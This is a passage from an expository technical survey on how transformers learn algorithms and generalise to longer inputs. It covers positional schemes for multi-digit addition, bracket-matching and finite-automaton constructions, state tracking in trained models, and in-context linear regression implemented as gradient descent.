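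The researchers trained 20 models for each format and training length, and tested them on 50-digit sums. With hints, models did well on random sums in either digit order. On sums with the longest possible chain of carries, most models trained on reversed sums were perfect once training lengths exceeded 40 digits, but models that wrote the leftmost digit first did not generalise at all. The leftmost-digit-first models did succeed when the researchers made long chains of carries as common as short ones in the training data. This fits the conjecture's third condition, that the data must rule out shorter programs that fail elsewhere.

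Lee and colleagues observed in 2023 that reversing the digits makes addition easier, and the RASP-L program later offered an explanation. The same reasoning also led to new formats, including a scratchpad for parity that lists the hint of each 1 in the input, followed by the parity so far. All the models trained with this scratchpad on up to 40 bits were perfect on 50 bits. The reasoning also predicted that one format would do harm. For finding the most frequent symbol, a scratchpad that no short RASP-L program can produce made the final answers worse than no scratchpad at all.

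These tests concern accuracy only. The researchers did not look inside the trained adders to see whether they follow the program.

Index hints double the length of the text, which can quadruple the time and memory needed for training, and the model has to write the hints as well as the digits. Results also vary a great deal between runs. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) combined hints and reversed digits with FIRE, a positional encoding that adds a learned function of distance to the attention scores. They also drew the positions in training from a larger range than the training sums needed. After training on up to 40 digits, their best run was at least 98% accurate on 100-digit sums. Other runs, which differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, scored 0% on 90-digit sums.

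### Abacus embeddings

The column labels can also go into the positional encoding, which leaves the text unchanged. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, did this with what they call Abacus embeddings. They write every number with the units first and count positions from the start of each number. The sum 653 + 49 = 702 becomes:

```
token      3  5  6  +  9  4  =  2  0  7
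position   1  2  3  0  1  2  0  1  2  3
```

Digits in the same column share a position number, and the model learns one vector for each number. If training used only the numbers 1 to 20, the vector for 21 would still have its random initial values when a longer sum used it. McLeish and colleagues therefore start the numbering at a random number between 1 and 100 during training, and at 1 during testing.

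The 16-layer models were trained for one day on a single graphics processor, using numbers of up to 20 digits. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, an ordinary transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy over three runs. A version that ran the same eight layers twice and fed the input back in at each layer averaged 99.1%. In a separate test with starting numbers of up to 101, all five models were at least 95% accurate on 120-digit sums.

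The limit of 120 comes from the encoding, since a 20-digit number whose first digit is at position 101 ends at position 120. Training with larger starting positions raises the limit, but the largest positions then come up rarely and the model learns their vectors poorly.

McLeish and colleagues based Abacus embeddings on the way people align digits in columns. They did not derive the encoding from a construction or prove one afterwards. They suspected that alignment was harder for transformers than the arithmetic, and tested this on a task that requires alignment but no carries, in which the model combines two strings of bits position by position. Abacus embeddings greatly improved accuracy on longer strings there too, which supports their explanation but does not show how the trained adders work.

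### Position coupling and its one-layer construction

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, arrived at almost the same encoding independently. They reverse only the answer, and pad the numbers with zeros. If the count starts at 6, the example becomes:

```
token      6  5  3  +  0  4  9  =  2  0  7  0
position   6  7  8  9  6  7  8  9  8  7  6  5
```

The starting number is again random in training. One-layer models with four attention heads generalised far beyond their training lengths. The table gives the greatest length at which median accuracy over eight runs was above 95%. These tests stopped at 200 digits, but in a separate experiment a one-layer model trained on up to 160 digits did well on 500-digit sums.

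| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added reliably |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits |

With index hints instead, six-layer models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could add numbers of at most 50 digits and failed completely at 70 digits and above. One-layer models with hints could not fit the training data.

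Two details make the results for position coupling look slightly better than they are. Cho and colleagues kept the model from each run that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so they used long sums to select the models, though not to train them. They also drew the digits at random. Fewer than one in a thousand random 200-digit sums contain a carry that passes through five or more columns, so a model could fail on all such sums and still score above 95%. Long carries should matter less with reversed answers, where each step depends only on the previous column, but these scores do not confirm that.

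Cho and colleagues then explain the results with a construction, a one-layer transformer with two heads whose weights they set by hand. Suppose it has written 2 0 and needs the next digit, which has position number 6:

- One head attends to the two earlier digits with position number 6. They are 6 and 0, and their sum without a carry is 6.
- The other head attends to the three digits with position number 7, which are 5, 4 and the answer digit 0. Since 5 + 4 is 9 and the answer digit is 0, there must be a carry.

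The feed-forward layer adds the two results and outputs 7. This is the same carry rule as in the RASP-L program, and the five-parameter adder of the previous section also compares a column's digits with its answer. That adder even used a form of position coupling, because its positional encoding repeated every 11 places, but this worked only for one fixed length. With vectors of d entries, Cho and colleagues' construction adds numbers of up to

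2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits. A width of 37 is enough for 1,022 digits, and two more entries roughly double that.

A one-layer, two-head model trained on up to five digits showed the attention patterns predicted from the construction on 10,000 six-digit sums. In one head, each answer position attended to the two digits it had to add, and in the other, to the three digits that determine the carry. Quirke and Barez had found a similar division of labour in their five-digit adder.

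The match is closer than most of the matches between RASP programs and trained models described earlier, but the evidence has gaps. The researchers compared attention patterns but did not alter them to see whether the answers changed as predicted. The model they examined also had two heads and was given sums only one digit longer than those in training, whereas the models that reached 200 digits had four heads. The four-head models plausibly use the same mechanism, but the comparison does not establish that they do.

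A one-layer model needs the encoding partly because, without any positional information, it provably gives the same first answer digit for every reordering of the digits before the equals sign. Cho and colleagues calculated that such a model could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right. The proof does not apply to deeper models, which can work out positions from the causal mask.

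Models with one to five layers performed similarly, but the median six-layer model did slightly worse on long sums, even though it could represent the same algorithm. The best six-layer runs were still nearly perfect at 200 digits. Cho and colleagues suspect that larger models more easily learn shortcuts that work only on the training lengths.

### Adding many numbers

With more than two numbers, a model without a scratchpad has to read one digit from every number before it can write a digit of the answer. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, remove this step with a scratchpad of running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the model writes the totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its units first:

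```
057+048+096=000>750>501>102
```

Each total requires only one addition, but the model has to know which two numbers to add. Every digit therefore gets two position numbers, one for its column and one for the place of its number in the list:

| Number | 057 | 048 | 096 | 000 | 750 | 501 | 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 |
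| Place in list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To write the last total, the model adds 096 and 501, which both have place number 3. It uses the column numbers to align their digits.

The training sums had at most ten numbers of up to ten digits. On every combination up to 30 numbers of 30 digits, two-layer models with two heads per layer had a median accuracy of at least 90% over six runs. A correct answer to the largest sums requires writing 1,023 tokens without a mistake, so the error rate per token is about one in 10,000. The main six-layer model did worse, with a median accuracy of 67.8% on its hardest combination. With the same scratchpad, models that used FIRE or no positional encoding already failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

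Cho and colleagues again prove that a small hand-built network can do the task, this time with one layer and four heads. At each step, it needs to attend to only a fixed number of tokens, however many numbers are being added. A trained model of the same size behaved similarly on sums of eleven 11-digit numbers. At most steps, each head focused on a digit in the input, a digit in the scratchpad or both. By contrast, a model with FIRE and no scratchpad attended to all eleven numbers at once.

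One-layer models with two heads could add more numbers but failed on longer ones. The researchers take this as support for their four-head construction, but the theorem proves only that four heads are enough, not that two would fail.

The same approach extends to multiplication, with three position numbers per digit and a scratchpad that multiplies by one digit at a time, then adds the products. Models trained on factors of up to ten digits reached a median accuracy over four runs of at least 78.55% when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15. Accuracy was lower than for addition, and over a smaller range of lengths.

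### Copying a Turing machine's tape

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for a format that does not depend on the structure of addition. A Turing machine changes its tape at only one cell per step, so each state of the tape is a copy of the last with a small edit. Transformers can learn to copy long strings if they have a suitable positional encoding. Hou and colleagues therefore have the model write out the whole tape after every step. In their compact format, 653 + 49 looks like this, one step per line:

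```
653+49
65d+4j(1,2)
6f+e(1,02)
g+^(0,702)
702
```

The letters a to j stand for 0 to 9 and mark the digits the machine is working on. In the second line, d and j are 3 and 9. The brackets contain the carry, 1, and the answer so far, 2. The next line drops the two used digits and moves on to 5 and 4. A caret shows that a number has run out of digits.

This method uses Hard-ALiBi, an encoding that assigns no position numbers to tokens. It restricts some heads to the most recent tokens and gives the others no positional information. In Hou and colleagues' 12-layer adder, six of the 16 heads in each layer were limited to windows of one to six tokens, and the other ten had no limit.

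After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model was 98% accurate on 100-digit sums. Five runs with different random seeds varied considerably on longer sums, although Hou and colleagues judged them more robust than those of Zhou and colleagues. The format also uses roughly 16,000 tokens for a 100-digit sum, while the answer under position coupling takes about 100.

Unlike the Turing-machine proofs discussed earlier, the accompanying construction, a RASP program, does no arithmetic on positions. It identifies each place on the tape by the n symbols before it, finds the same symbols in the previous copy of the tape, and copies what came next, with changes near the machine's head. It works only if no string of n symbols occurs twice on the tape. Random digits usually meet this condition for moderate n, but a number such as 1,000,000,000 does not. The tests used random digits, so they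 provide little evidence about such numbers.

Hou and colleagues present the program as further motivation for their format, which they based on Turing machines and earlier work on copying. They did not check whether the trained models match strings of symbols in this way.

The format carried over to other tasks. Again trained on up to 50 digits, the model multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers with about 97% accuracy. On ten randomly generated Turing machines, models predicted the next state of the tape almost perfectly for tapes two to three times as long as those in training. This tested only single steps, and small errors could build up over a full run. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy sometimes fell soon after the training lengths, so they have not shown that transformers can learn every algorithm in a way that generalizes to longer inputs.

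### Who did the hard part?

One could object that the designer supplied the hard part of the algorithm in all these experiments. Under position coupling, ordinary code decides which digits belong in the same column before the model runs. The model still has to learn how to add two digits and when to carry, but not how to find the columns, so even a model that adds 200-digit numbers this way has learned only part of addition from examples.

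Supplying one part of the solution at a time shows which part training had failed to find. As a control, Cho and colleagues gave models ordinary consecutive position numbers with a random start, so that training covered the whole range of positions but did not link digits in the same column. These models generalised poorly, so the improvement comes from linking the columns and not just from training more position vectors. The experiments with index hints separate alignment from carrying. When the hints supplied the columns but the answer began with its leftmost digit, models still failed on long chains of carries. Reversing the answer, or including more long chains in training, solved that problem. Lee and colleagues found that reversing the digits without labelling the columns did not produce generalisation to longer sums.

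I think the reply is right about addition, but it also implies that the objection's main point is correct. The experiments show what training lacked by having a person supply it, so success depends on how well that person's design fits the task.

McLeish and colleagues' results on sorting show this dependence. They trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits:

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
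|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55% | 69% | 67% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21% | 10% | 21% |
| Both longer | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Abacus embeddings mark columns within a number, and they helped with longer numbers. They don't encode a number's place in the list, and they did worse than FIRE on longer lists. In multiplication, Abacus models were nearly perfect on the training lengths of up to 15 digits but generalised poorly beyond them, while the version with three position numbers and a scratchpad had some success.

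With a suitable design, coupling also works outside arithmetic. Ordinary transformers fail to copy strings with repeated symbols, but Cho and colleagues gave each symbol the same position number as its copy, and models trained on up to 40 symbols were nearly perfect at 300. For a task that requires counting the mines around each square of a grid, they used separate position numbers for rows and columns. Models trained on grids of up to 9 by 9 stayed above 98% accuracy up to 12 by 12 when rows and columns shared one set of learned vectors. With two sets, the method worked only up to 10 by 10, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the difference.

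### Encodings that need no knowledge of the task

A language model receives too many kinds of text for anyone to assign matching position numbers to all of it by hand. McLeish and colleagues showed that Abacus embeddings can be combined with general encodings, but did not test the combination on ordinary language. More recent work has therefore studied what general encodings can do alone.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) gives a way to predict length generalisation before training. It studies attention heads that use only position, and measures the share of cases where a head fitted at one length still attends to the right position at a longer length. With RoPE, a common encoding that rotates queries and keys so that scores depend on distance, this share is 1 when the target is always the previous token and 0 for copying, where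 the distance to the target grows with the string. The paper proves that a share of 1 guarantees length generalisation, and the measure clearly separated successes from failures in 2,625 measurements on trained models.

Ordinary addition has the same growing distances as copying, so the theory helps to explain why general encodings struggle with it. The theory also suggests that index hints work because they make a column's position part of the content. A head can still succeed when the share is 0 if it finds its target by content, as in the paper's induction task.

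Abacus embeddings and position coupling both use absolute position numbers, and random starting positions let them generalise to several times the training length, up to a maximum chosen in advance. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) therefore goes too far when it claims that a model with absolute positions cannot generalise to sequences longer than those in training. It leaves out positional encodings for that reason. Leaving them out suits sorting, where input order is irrelevant, but it did not work for addition in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

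The model can also produce the position numbers itself. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) notes that position coupling works only where a fixed rule links each token, including those in the scratchpad, to a place in the input. It proposes Predictive Position Coupling, in which the model predicts a position number along with each new token, and both become part of the next input. The designer no longer needs a rule that fixes every number in advance, but the training examples must still include suitable numbers.

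*Position as Probability* (2025) drops this requirement too. Its model keeps a probability distribution over possible positions at each token, and learned gates decide whether to reset the position, increase it or decrease it. In principle, such a model could rediscover the Abacus scheme by resetting at the start of each number and counting up from there. The paper reports much higher accuracy on arithmetic than models with random or absent positions, without any labels for the columns. But the evidence comes from arithmetic, copying and similar exercises, where a simple count is often all that the model needs. (A later section compares nine general encodings across a wider set of tasks.)

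## Brackets and finite automata: several solutions to one task

Column addition requires remembering only the carry from one column to the next. In many other tasks too, a fixed rule updates a state with each new symbol, and the answer depends on the current state. If the number of possible states is finite, the rule describes a finite automaton. Parity is an automaton with two states, odd and even. Checking nested brackets also needs only finitely many states if the nesting depth is limited.

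An ordinary program updates the state one symbol at a time. A transformer with a few layers can't take hundreds of steps in a row, so it has to compute the state another way. It can do this in several ways, so it is hard to tell which one a trained model uses.

### Two constructions for nested brackets

In a well-nested string, each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open, so `([])` is valid and `([)]` is not. Programs usually check this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when they reach the matching closing bracket. The depth at any point is the number of brackets on the stack.

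Hahn's 2019 paper on the limits of self-attention also proved that transformers with hard attention can't check brackets of unlimited depth. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets a maximum depth D. This is realistic for natural language, since sentences rarely nest more than three deep. The paper gives two constructions.

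One construction uses hard attention and D + 1 layers to check a complete string. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. If the nearest one to the right of an opening bracket is a closing bracket of the same type, both count as matched from then on. If the types differ, the network records an error. On `([])`, the first layer matches the square brackets and the second matches the round ones. The last layer checks whether any bracket has an error or is still unmatched.

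The other construction predicts the next bracket and needs only two layers, whatever the value of D. In the first layer, uniform attention averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. At position i this gives the depth divided by i, which layer normalisation and the feed-forward layer turn into a direction that depends on the depth alone. In the second layer, each position attends to the latest opening bracket with the same depth as itself:

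```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6
token      (  [  ]  (  [  ]
depth      1  2  1  2  3  2
```

At position 6 the depth is 2. The opening brackets at positions 2 and 4 also have depth 2, and the head picks the later one, which is the round bracket at position 4. That bracket is on top of the stack, so the next closing bracket has to be round. The two candidates' scores differ only by their distance divided by the length of the string. The second layer therefore needs hard attention, and the network needs more precise numbers for longer strings. Yao and colleagues prove that with hard attention, the number of bits has to grow with log n even for depth 2.

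They also trained transformers on strings with eight types of bracket, a maximum depth of ten and up to 700 tokens. On strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens, only the models that received position as a single growing number, as in the construction, stayed nearly perfect. Models with sinusoidal or learned position vectors failed. Across 16 combinations of bracket types (up to 128) and depth (up to 15), two-layer models with the growing number scored above 99.9% on the training lengths and above 94% on longer strings. The construction was therefore a good guide to choosing a positional encoding.

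It also seemed to explain what trained models do. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, had reported attention maps compatible with a stack. Yao and colleagues pointed out that in these maps, the second layer often attends almost entirely to the bracket on top of the stack, as their second construction does.

### Why attention maps did not settle the question

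In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, and asked which second layers predict the next bracket correctly on strings of every length.

Let e(x) be the first layer's vector for bracket x, and let e(x)ᵀ M e(y) be the attention score when y attends to x. Let o and c be an opening bracket and its partner, and let y and y′ be any two closing brackets that leave something open. The theorem requires that

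(e(o) − e(c))ᵀ M (e(y) − e(y′)) = 0

Under what Wen and colleagues call the balance condition, the scores of o and c differ by the same amount whichever closing bracket attends to them. The model can then give o and c opposite values whose contributions always cancel. The condition is necessary if every opening bracket contributes something to the output and layer normalisation has no ε. It is sufficient given suitable first-layer vectors and a large enough feed-forward network.

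The proof that it is necessary uses the fact that inserting a matched pair into a string doesn't change which bracket is on top of the stack. If each inserted pair left a small residue in the attention output, the residues would dominate the output after thousands of insertions. Layer normalisation would then shrink everything else to almost nothing, including the information about which bracket is still open.

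Uniform attention meets the condition, because all its scores are equal. To see how it can solve the task, give each combination of bracket type and nesting level its own slot. An opening bracket adds 1 to its slot, and its partner subtracts 1:

| Token | Round, level 1 | Square, level 2 | Round, level 2 | Square, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | +1 | | | |
| `[` | | +1 | | |
| `]` | | −1 | | |
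| `(` | | | +1 | |
| `[` | | | | +1 |
| `]` | | | | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The deepest nonzero slot is for round brackets at level 2, so the next closing bracket has to be round. This is the same answer as before, but the attention map is uniform and contains no trace of a stack. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and the models reached over 99% accuracy.

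Ordinary training might still tend to produce the stack-like solution. This was tested by training two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. Each model predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training, but most of the attention maps were not stack-like.

The researchers then compared the maps of models trained from 40 random starts by summing the squared differences between two maps. The test string had four nested pairs of square brackets followed by four nested pairs of round ones.

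| Models | Average difference between maps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with positional encoding | 2.20 |
| Ordinary, without positional encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to give type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention maps, for comparison | 2.85 |

The ordinary models' attention maps differed from each other nearly as much as random ones. This doesn't show that training found 40 different algorithms, because two models can both cancel matched pairs while spreading their attention differently, if their value matrices compensate. The low figure in the third row suggests that much of the variety comes from the first layer's output.

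A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy a string of brackets, and its head attended almost only to closing brackets, even though copying each token in place needs no attention because the residual stream already carries the token to the output. They also proved that inspecting a single weight matrix can mislead in a similar way, since deleting weights from a large random transformer can almost always produce two transformers that behave differently but share any one chosen matrix.

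### The program inside a trained bracket model

The decompilation method of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem by testing a whole program against a model's outputs. They applied it to models trained on one type of bracket, which had to list the symbols allowed next at each point. For a maximum depth of four, the recovered program has only four lines. Uniform attention computes the shares of start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets so far, and the feed-forward layer applies three thresholds:

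- Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share.
- A closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

After `(()`, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. Opening minus closing is 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so the depth is 1 and the model allows either bracket but not the end of the string. After `((((`, the difference is 4/5, four times the marker's share of 1/5, so the depth is 4 and the model allows only a closing bracket.

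This closely resembles the first layer of Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction, which also finds the depth by averaging. The program has no counterpart to the second layer, because with one type of bracket it doesn't matter which bracket is on top of the stack. We therefore can't learn from it whether models trained on several types look up the top of the stack, cancel matched pairs or do something else.

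The program does suggest why a start marker matters. Without one, `(` and `((` both consist entirely of open brackets, so a model that relies on averages can't distinguish depth 1 from depth 2. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found that models with a start symbol generalised to longer and deeper strings. With two bracket types, models without the symbol failed completely on long strings, while models with it reached 58.82%.

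The programs recovered for maximum depths of two and twelve give opening and closing brackets different attention weights, and their later steps are more complicated variants of the same counting algorithm. This is direct evidence that attention can differ while the algorithm stays largely the same.

### Eight steps in three rounds

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) gave constructions for finite automata in general. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps. One shortcut works for every finite automaton by combining the steps with each other before applying them to a state.

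Take three cups in a row, with a ball under one of them. Step A swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and step B swaps those in places 2 and 3. Each step is a function that gives the ball's new place for each old one. Step A sends a ball from places 1, 2 and 3 to places 2, 1 and 3, so we can write it as 213. Step B is 132. Now take the eight steps A B A B A A B A and combine neighbours:

| Round | Combined steps | | | |
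|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 1–2: 312 | Steps 3–4: 312 | Steps 5–6: 123 | Steps 7–8: 231 |
| 2 | Steps 1–4: 231 | Steps 5–8: 231 | | |
| 3 | Steps 1–8: 312 | | | |

For the first entry, a ball in place 1 moves to place 2 under A and then to place 3 under B, so the first digit is 3. The last row gives the effect of all eight steps. A ball that starts in place 1 ends in place 3, and following it one step at a time gives the same result. The method works because function composition is associative, so the steps can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same.

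In a transformer, each round takes one layer. Every position fetches a function from one place back in the first round, two places back in the second and four places back in the third, and the feed-forward layer looks up the combination of that function and the position's own. The function at position 8 therefore covers steps 7–8, then 5–8, then 1–8. The other positions compute their own states at the same time. A hundred steps take seven rounds, and the width the network needs grows at most with the square of the number of states.

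Some automata have even shorter shortcuts. One layer is enough for parity, as in the Sum + Modulo program described earlier. Two layers are enough for a walker on a line with a wall at each end. The network finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up the moves since then.

More generally, a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes shows that any automaton in a large class, called solvable, can be built from counters that wrap around and memories that a symbol can reset. A single layer can simulate either kind of part, so the number of layers needed depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. The three cups are solvable. A fixed number of layers can't track shuffles of five objects, which aren't solvable, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

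### Which shortcuts training finds, and how they break

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 steps. For every automaton, at least one model was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. These results come from the best of 20 runs, and training was often unstable. More complex automata needed more layers, as the theory suggests.

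In a model of the walker, some heads averaged evenly over the sequence and others attended to the last visit to the left or right wall, which matches the two-layer construction. This is stronger evidence than a stack-like map because the input doesn't mark the visits to the walls, so earlier layers must have computed something about them. But the heads that attended to wall visits were in the fourth layer of a deeper network, and the researchers didn't intervene on them. The researchers state that they do not claim their networks implement the constructions.

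The parity models had trained on strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. When the researchers made 1s rarer or more common, accuracy fell, and the mistakes came on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. These mistakes suggest that the models, like the parity models described earlier, use a lookup table of counts.

Accuracy on both parity and brackets also dropped sharply for longer strings. Shifting the positions at random during training helped but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one symbol at a time, and transformers that wrote each state on a scratchpad and had a built-in bias toward recent tokens both kept perfect accuracy in these tests.

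Combining steps in pairs should be less vulnerable to a change in the mix of symbols. Three cups allow only six different shuffles, however many steps there are, so an intermediate result is unlikely to be unfamiliar to the model. But each doubling of the length requires another round, and a trained network has a fixed number of layers.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested directly whether trained models combine steps in pairs. They trained language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on about a million sequences, each made up of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the model had to give the current arrangement. They worked out what traces four possible algorithms would leave inside a network, then looked for those traces.

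Their main test used two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They ran the model on one, overwrote the activations from the first position up to some later position with those from the other, and checked whether the final answer changed to match. Doing this at every layer reveals how far information about the first shuffle has travelled. For eight steps, the predictions are:

| Algorithm | Position that holds the effect of step 1, layer by layer |
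|---|---|
| One step per layer | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| All steps at once | 1, then 8 after a fixed number of layers |
| Pairs | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity first, then pairs | The parity reaches 8 early; the rest moves 1, 2, 4, 8 |

Here parity means whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. In the cup example, all eight steps are swaps, so the result is even. This narrows the six possible arrangements to 123, 231 and 312, and the model still has to compute which one is correct.

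The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the pairs algorithm and the other the parity-first algorithm. Sometimes two models ended up in different groups even though they differed only in the order of their training data. Li and colleagues found no sign of the other two algorithms, even for three objects, where a fixed number of layers would be enough.

Other tests gave the same grouping. The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the parity from each layer's activations. The probes worked from the early or middle layers in the parity-first models, but only in the final layer or not at all in the pairs models. The parity-first models also had heads in their early layers that attended to the odd shuffles, and they learned the parity for whole sequences before they learned the arrangements.

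The choice of algorithm affected performance. Both groups were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but the pairs models usually stayed accurate on longer inputs than the parity-first models did. The parity-first models still got the parity right at lengths where they already got the arrangement wrong.

Li and colleagues could also influence which solution a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn pairs, but learned parity first if the researchers initially trained them to predict only the parity. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two, with or without pretraining. Model size made little difference.

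Each algorithm would leave these traces, but finding them does not prove that a model uses that algorithm, as the researchers acknowledge. They describe the second stage of the parity-first algorithm only loosely, and that stage may rely partly on memorised cases. They also leave open whether language models use either algorithm to follow events described in ordinary text.

### When a construction helped and when it misled

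The pairs construction helped Li and colleagues because it gave them a specific prediction about the inside of the network, which they could compare with the predictions of rival algorithms and test by intervening. But they knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-first algorithm, so a researcher who tested only the published constructions would have explained only some of the models.

People drew the wrong conclusions when they treated the stack-like construction's attention pattern as the sign that a model had understood brackets. Many other patterns also work, so a model without this one may still have understood them. Finding the pattern doesn't prove much either, unless changing the attention changes the model's answers in the predicted way.

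For brackets, the balance condition that all good solutions satisfy was more useful than any single construction. Wen and colleagues measured how far trained models departed from this condition. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, models that departed further were less accurate. They then put matched brackets in front of the training strings and penalised the model if its predictions changed. This penalty required no assumption about what the attention map should look like, and it reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings. However, it also teaches the model directly to ignore matched brackets, so the experiment doesn't prove that better balance caused the improvement.

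## Linear regression from examples in the prompt: a construction that training reproduces

A language model can often do a new task after reading a few examples of it in the prompt, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning and often study it with linear regression. The prompt contains pairs (x, y) that follow a rule y = w·x, and the model has to predict y for a new x. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the model can't store it in its weights and has to work it out from the pairs.

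Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed a single attention layer that does linear regression on the examples in the prompt by gradient descent. When they trained such a layer, its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling, a much closer match than the bracket models in the previous section showed.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

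The gradient descent here adjusts the small model y = w·x, not the transformer. For N pairs, take the loss

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

and therefore changes the prediction for a query x_q by

Δw·x_q = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·x_q)

The last line has the form of attention. Each pair contributes its current error (the value) multiplied by the dot product of its input with the query (the score). Softmax would distort these scores, so von Oswald and colleagues leave it out. The result is called linear attention.

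Each token holds a pair (x, y), and the query token holds x_q and a 0. The query and key matrices copy x and ignore y. The value matrix computes w·x − y, using the starting value of w, and an output matrix multiplies the total by η/N. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a starting w of 0, the layer computes:

| Token | Score (key × query) | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
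| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |
| (3, 0) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to −30, and multiplying by η/2 gives −15η. The output step reverses the sign, so the prediction is 15η. One step of ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction. The gradient at w = 0 is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2)/2 = −5, so the step gives w = 5η and a prediction of 15η.

The pairs follow y = 2x, so the right answer is 6, and η = 0.4 produces it exactly. But the step size is built into the weights, and other prompts need different values. With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same layer would compute w = 4 and output 12.

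The layer also updates the examples. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.5 and changes the example tokens to (1, 1.5) and (2, 3), whose second entries are the residuals y − wx. A second layer of the same kind takes a gradient step on these residuals, which raises the prediction from 1.5 to 2.625. Two ordinary gradient descent steps give w = 0.875 and the same prediction. A stack of K layers therefore carries out K steps.

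### The trained layer and the constructed one

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten pairs, each with ten inputs and one output. Every training step used new rules and new inputs, and the loss was the squared error on the query. For comparison, they built a layer by hand and searched for its best step size on 10,000 tasks.

On 10,000 further tasks, the two layers made almost identical predictions. Their predictions also responded almost identically to changes in the query, so both layers had extracted nearly the same w from each prompt. Different algorithms could still produce this match, so the researchers compared the weights. In a linear attention layer, the weights affect the output only through two matrix products, one of the key and query matrices and one of the value and output matrices. Multiplying one product by a factor and dividing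 the other by it leaves the output unchanged. After the researchers corrected for this scaling, the trained products looked like the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either.

The two layers also failed in the same way. When inputs were larger than in training, the fixed step size was too large and both layers got worse together. Applying either layer repeatedly made its predictions diverge, but reducing each update to 75% of its size made both improve steadily for 50 steps.

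Deeper networks did not settle on the stacked construction. They did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a modified algorithm, which they call GD++, described them well. Besides updating y, each layer also transforms the inputs:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

The columns of X are the inputs in the prompt. Suppose XXᵀ has eigenvalues 10 and 1, so that no single step size suits both directions. With γ = 0.05, the transformation changes the eigenvalues to 2.5 and about 0.9, and one step size then works much better for both.

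For two layers with shared weights, GD++ with a tuned step size and γ matched the trained model's predictions and, after rescaling, its weights. For five layers with separate weights, GD++ with both numbers tuned in every layer closely matched the trained model's behaviour, but averaging the trained and constructed weights usually made the loss worse. The evidence that trained weights match the construction is therefore strongest for one layer and for layers that share weights.

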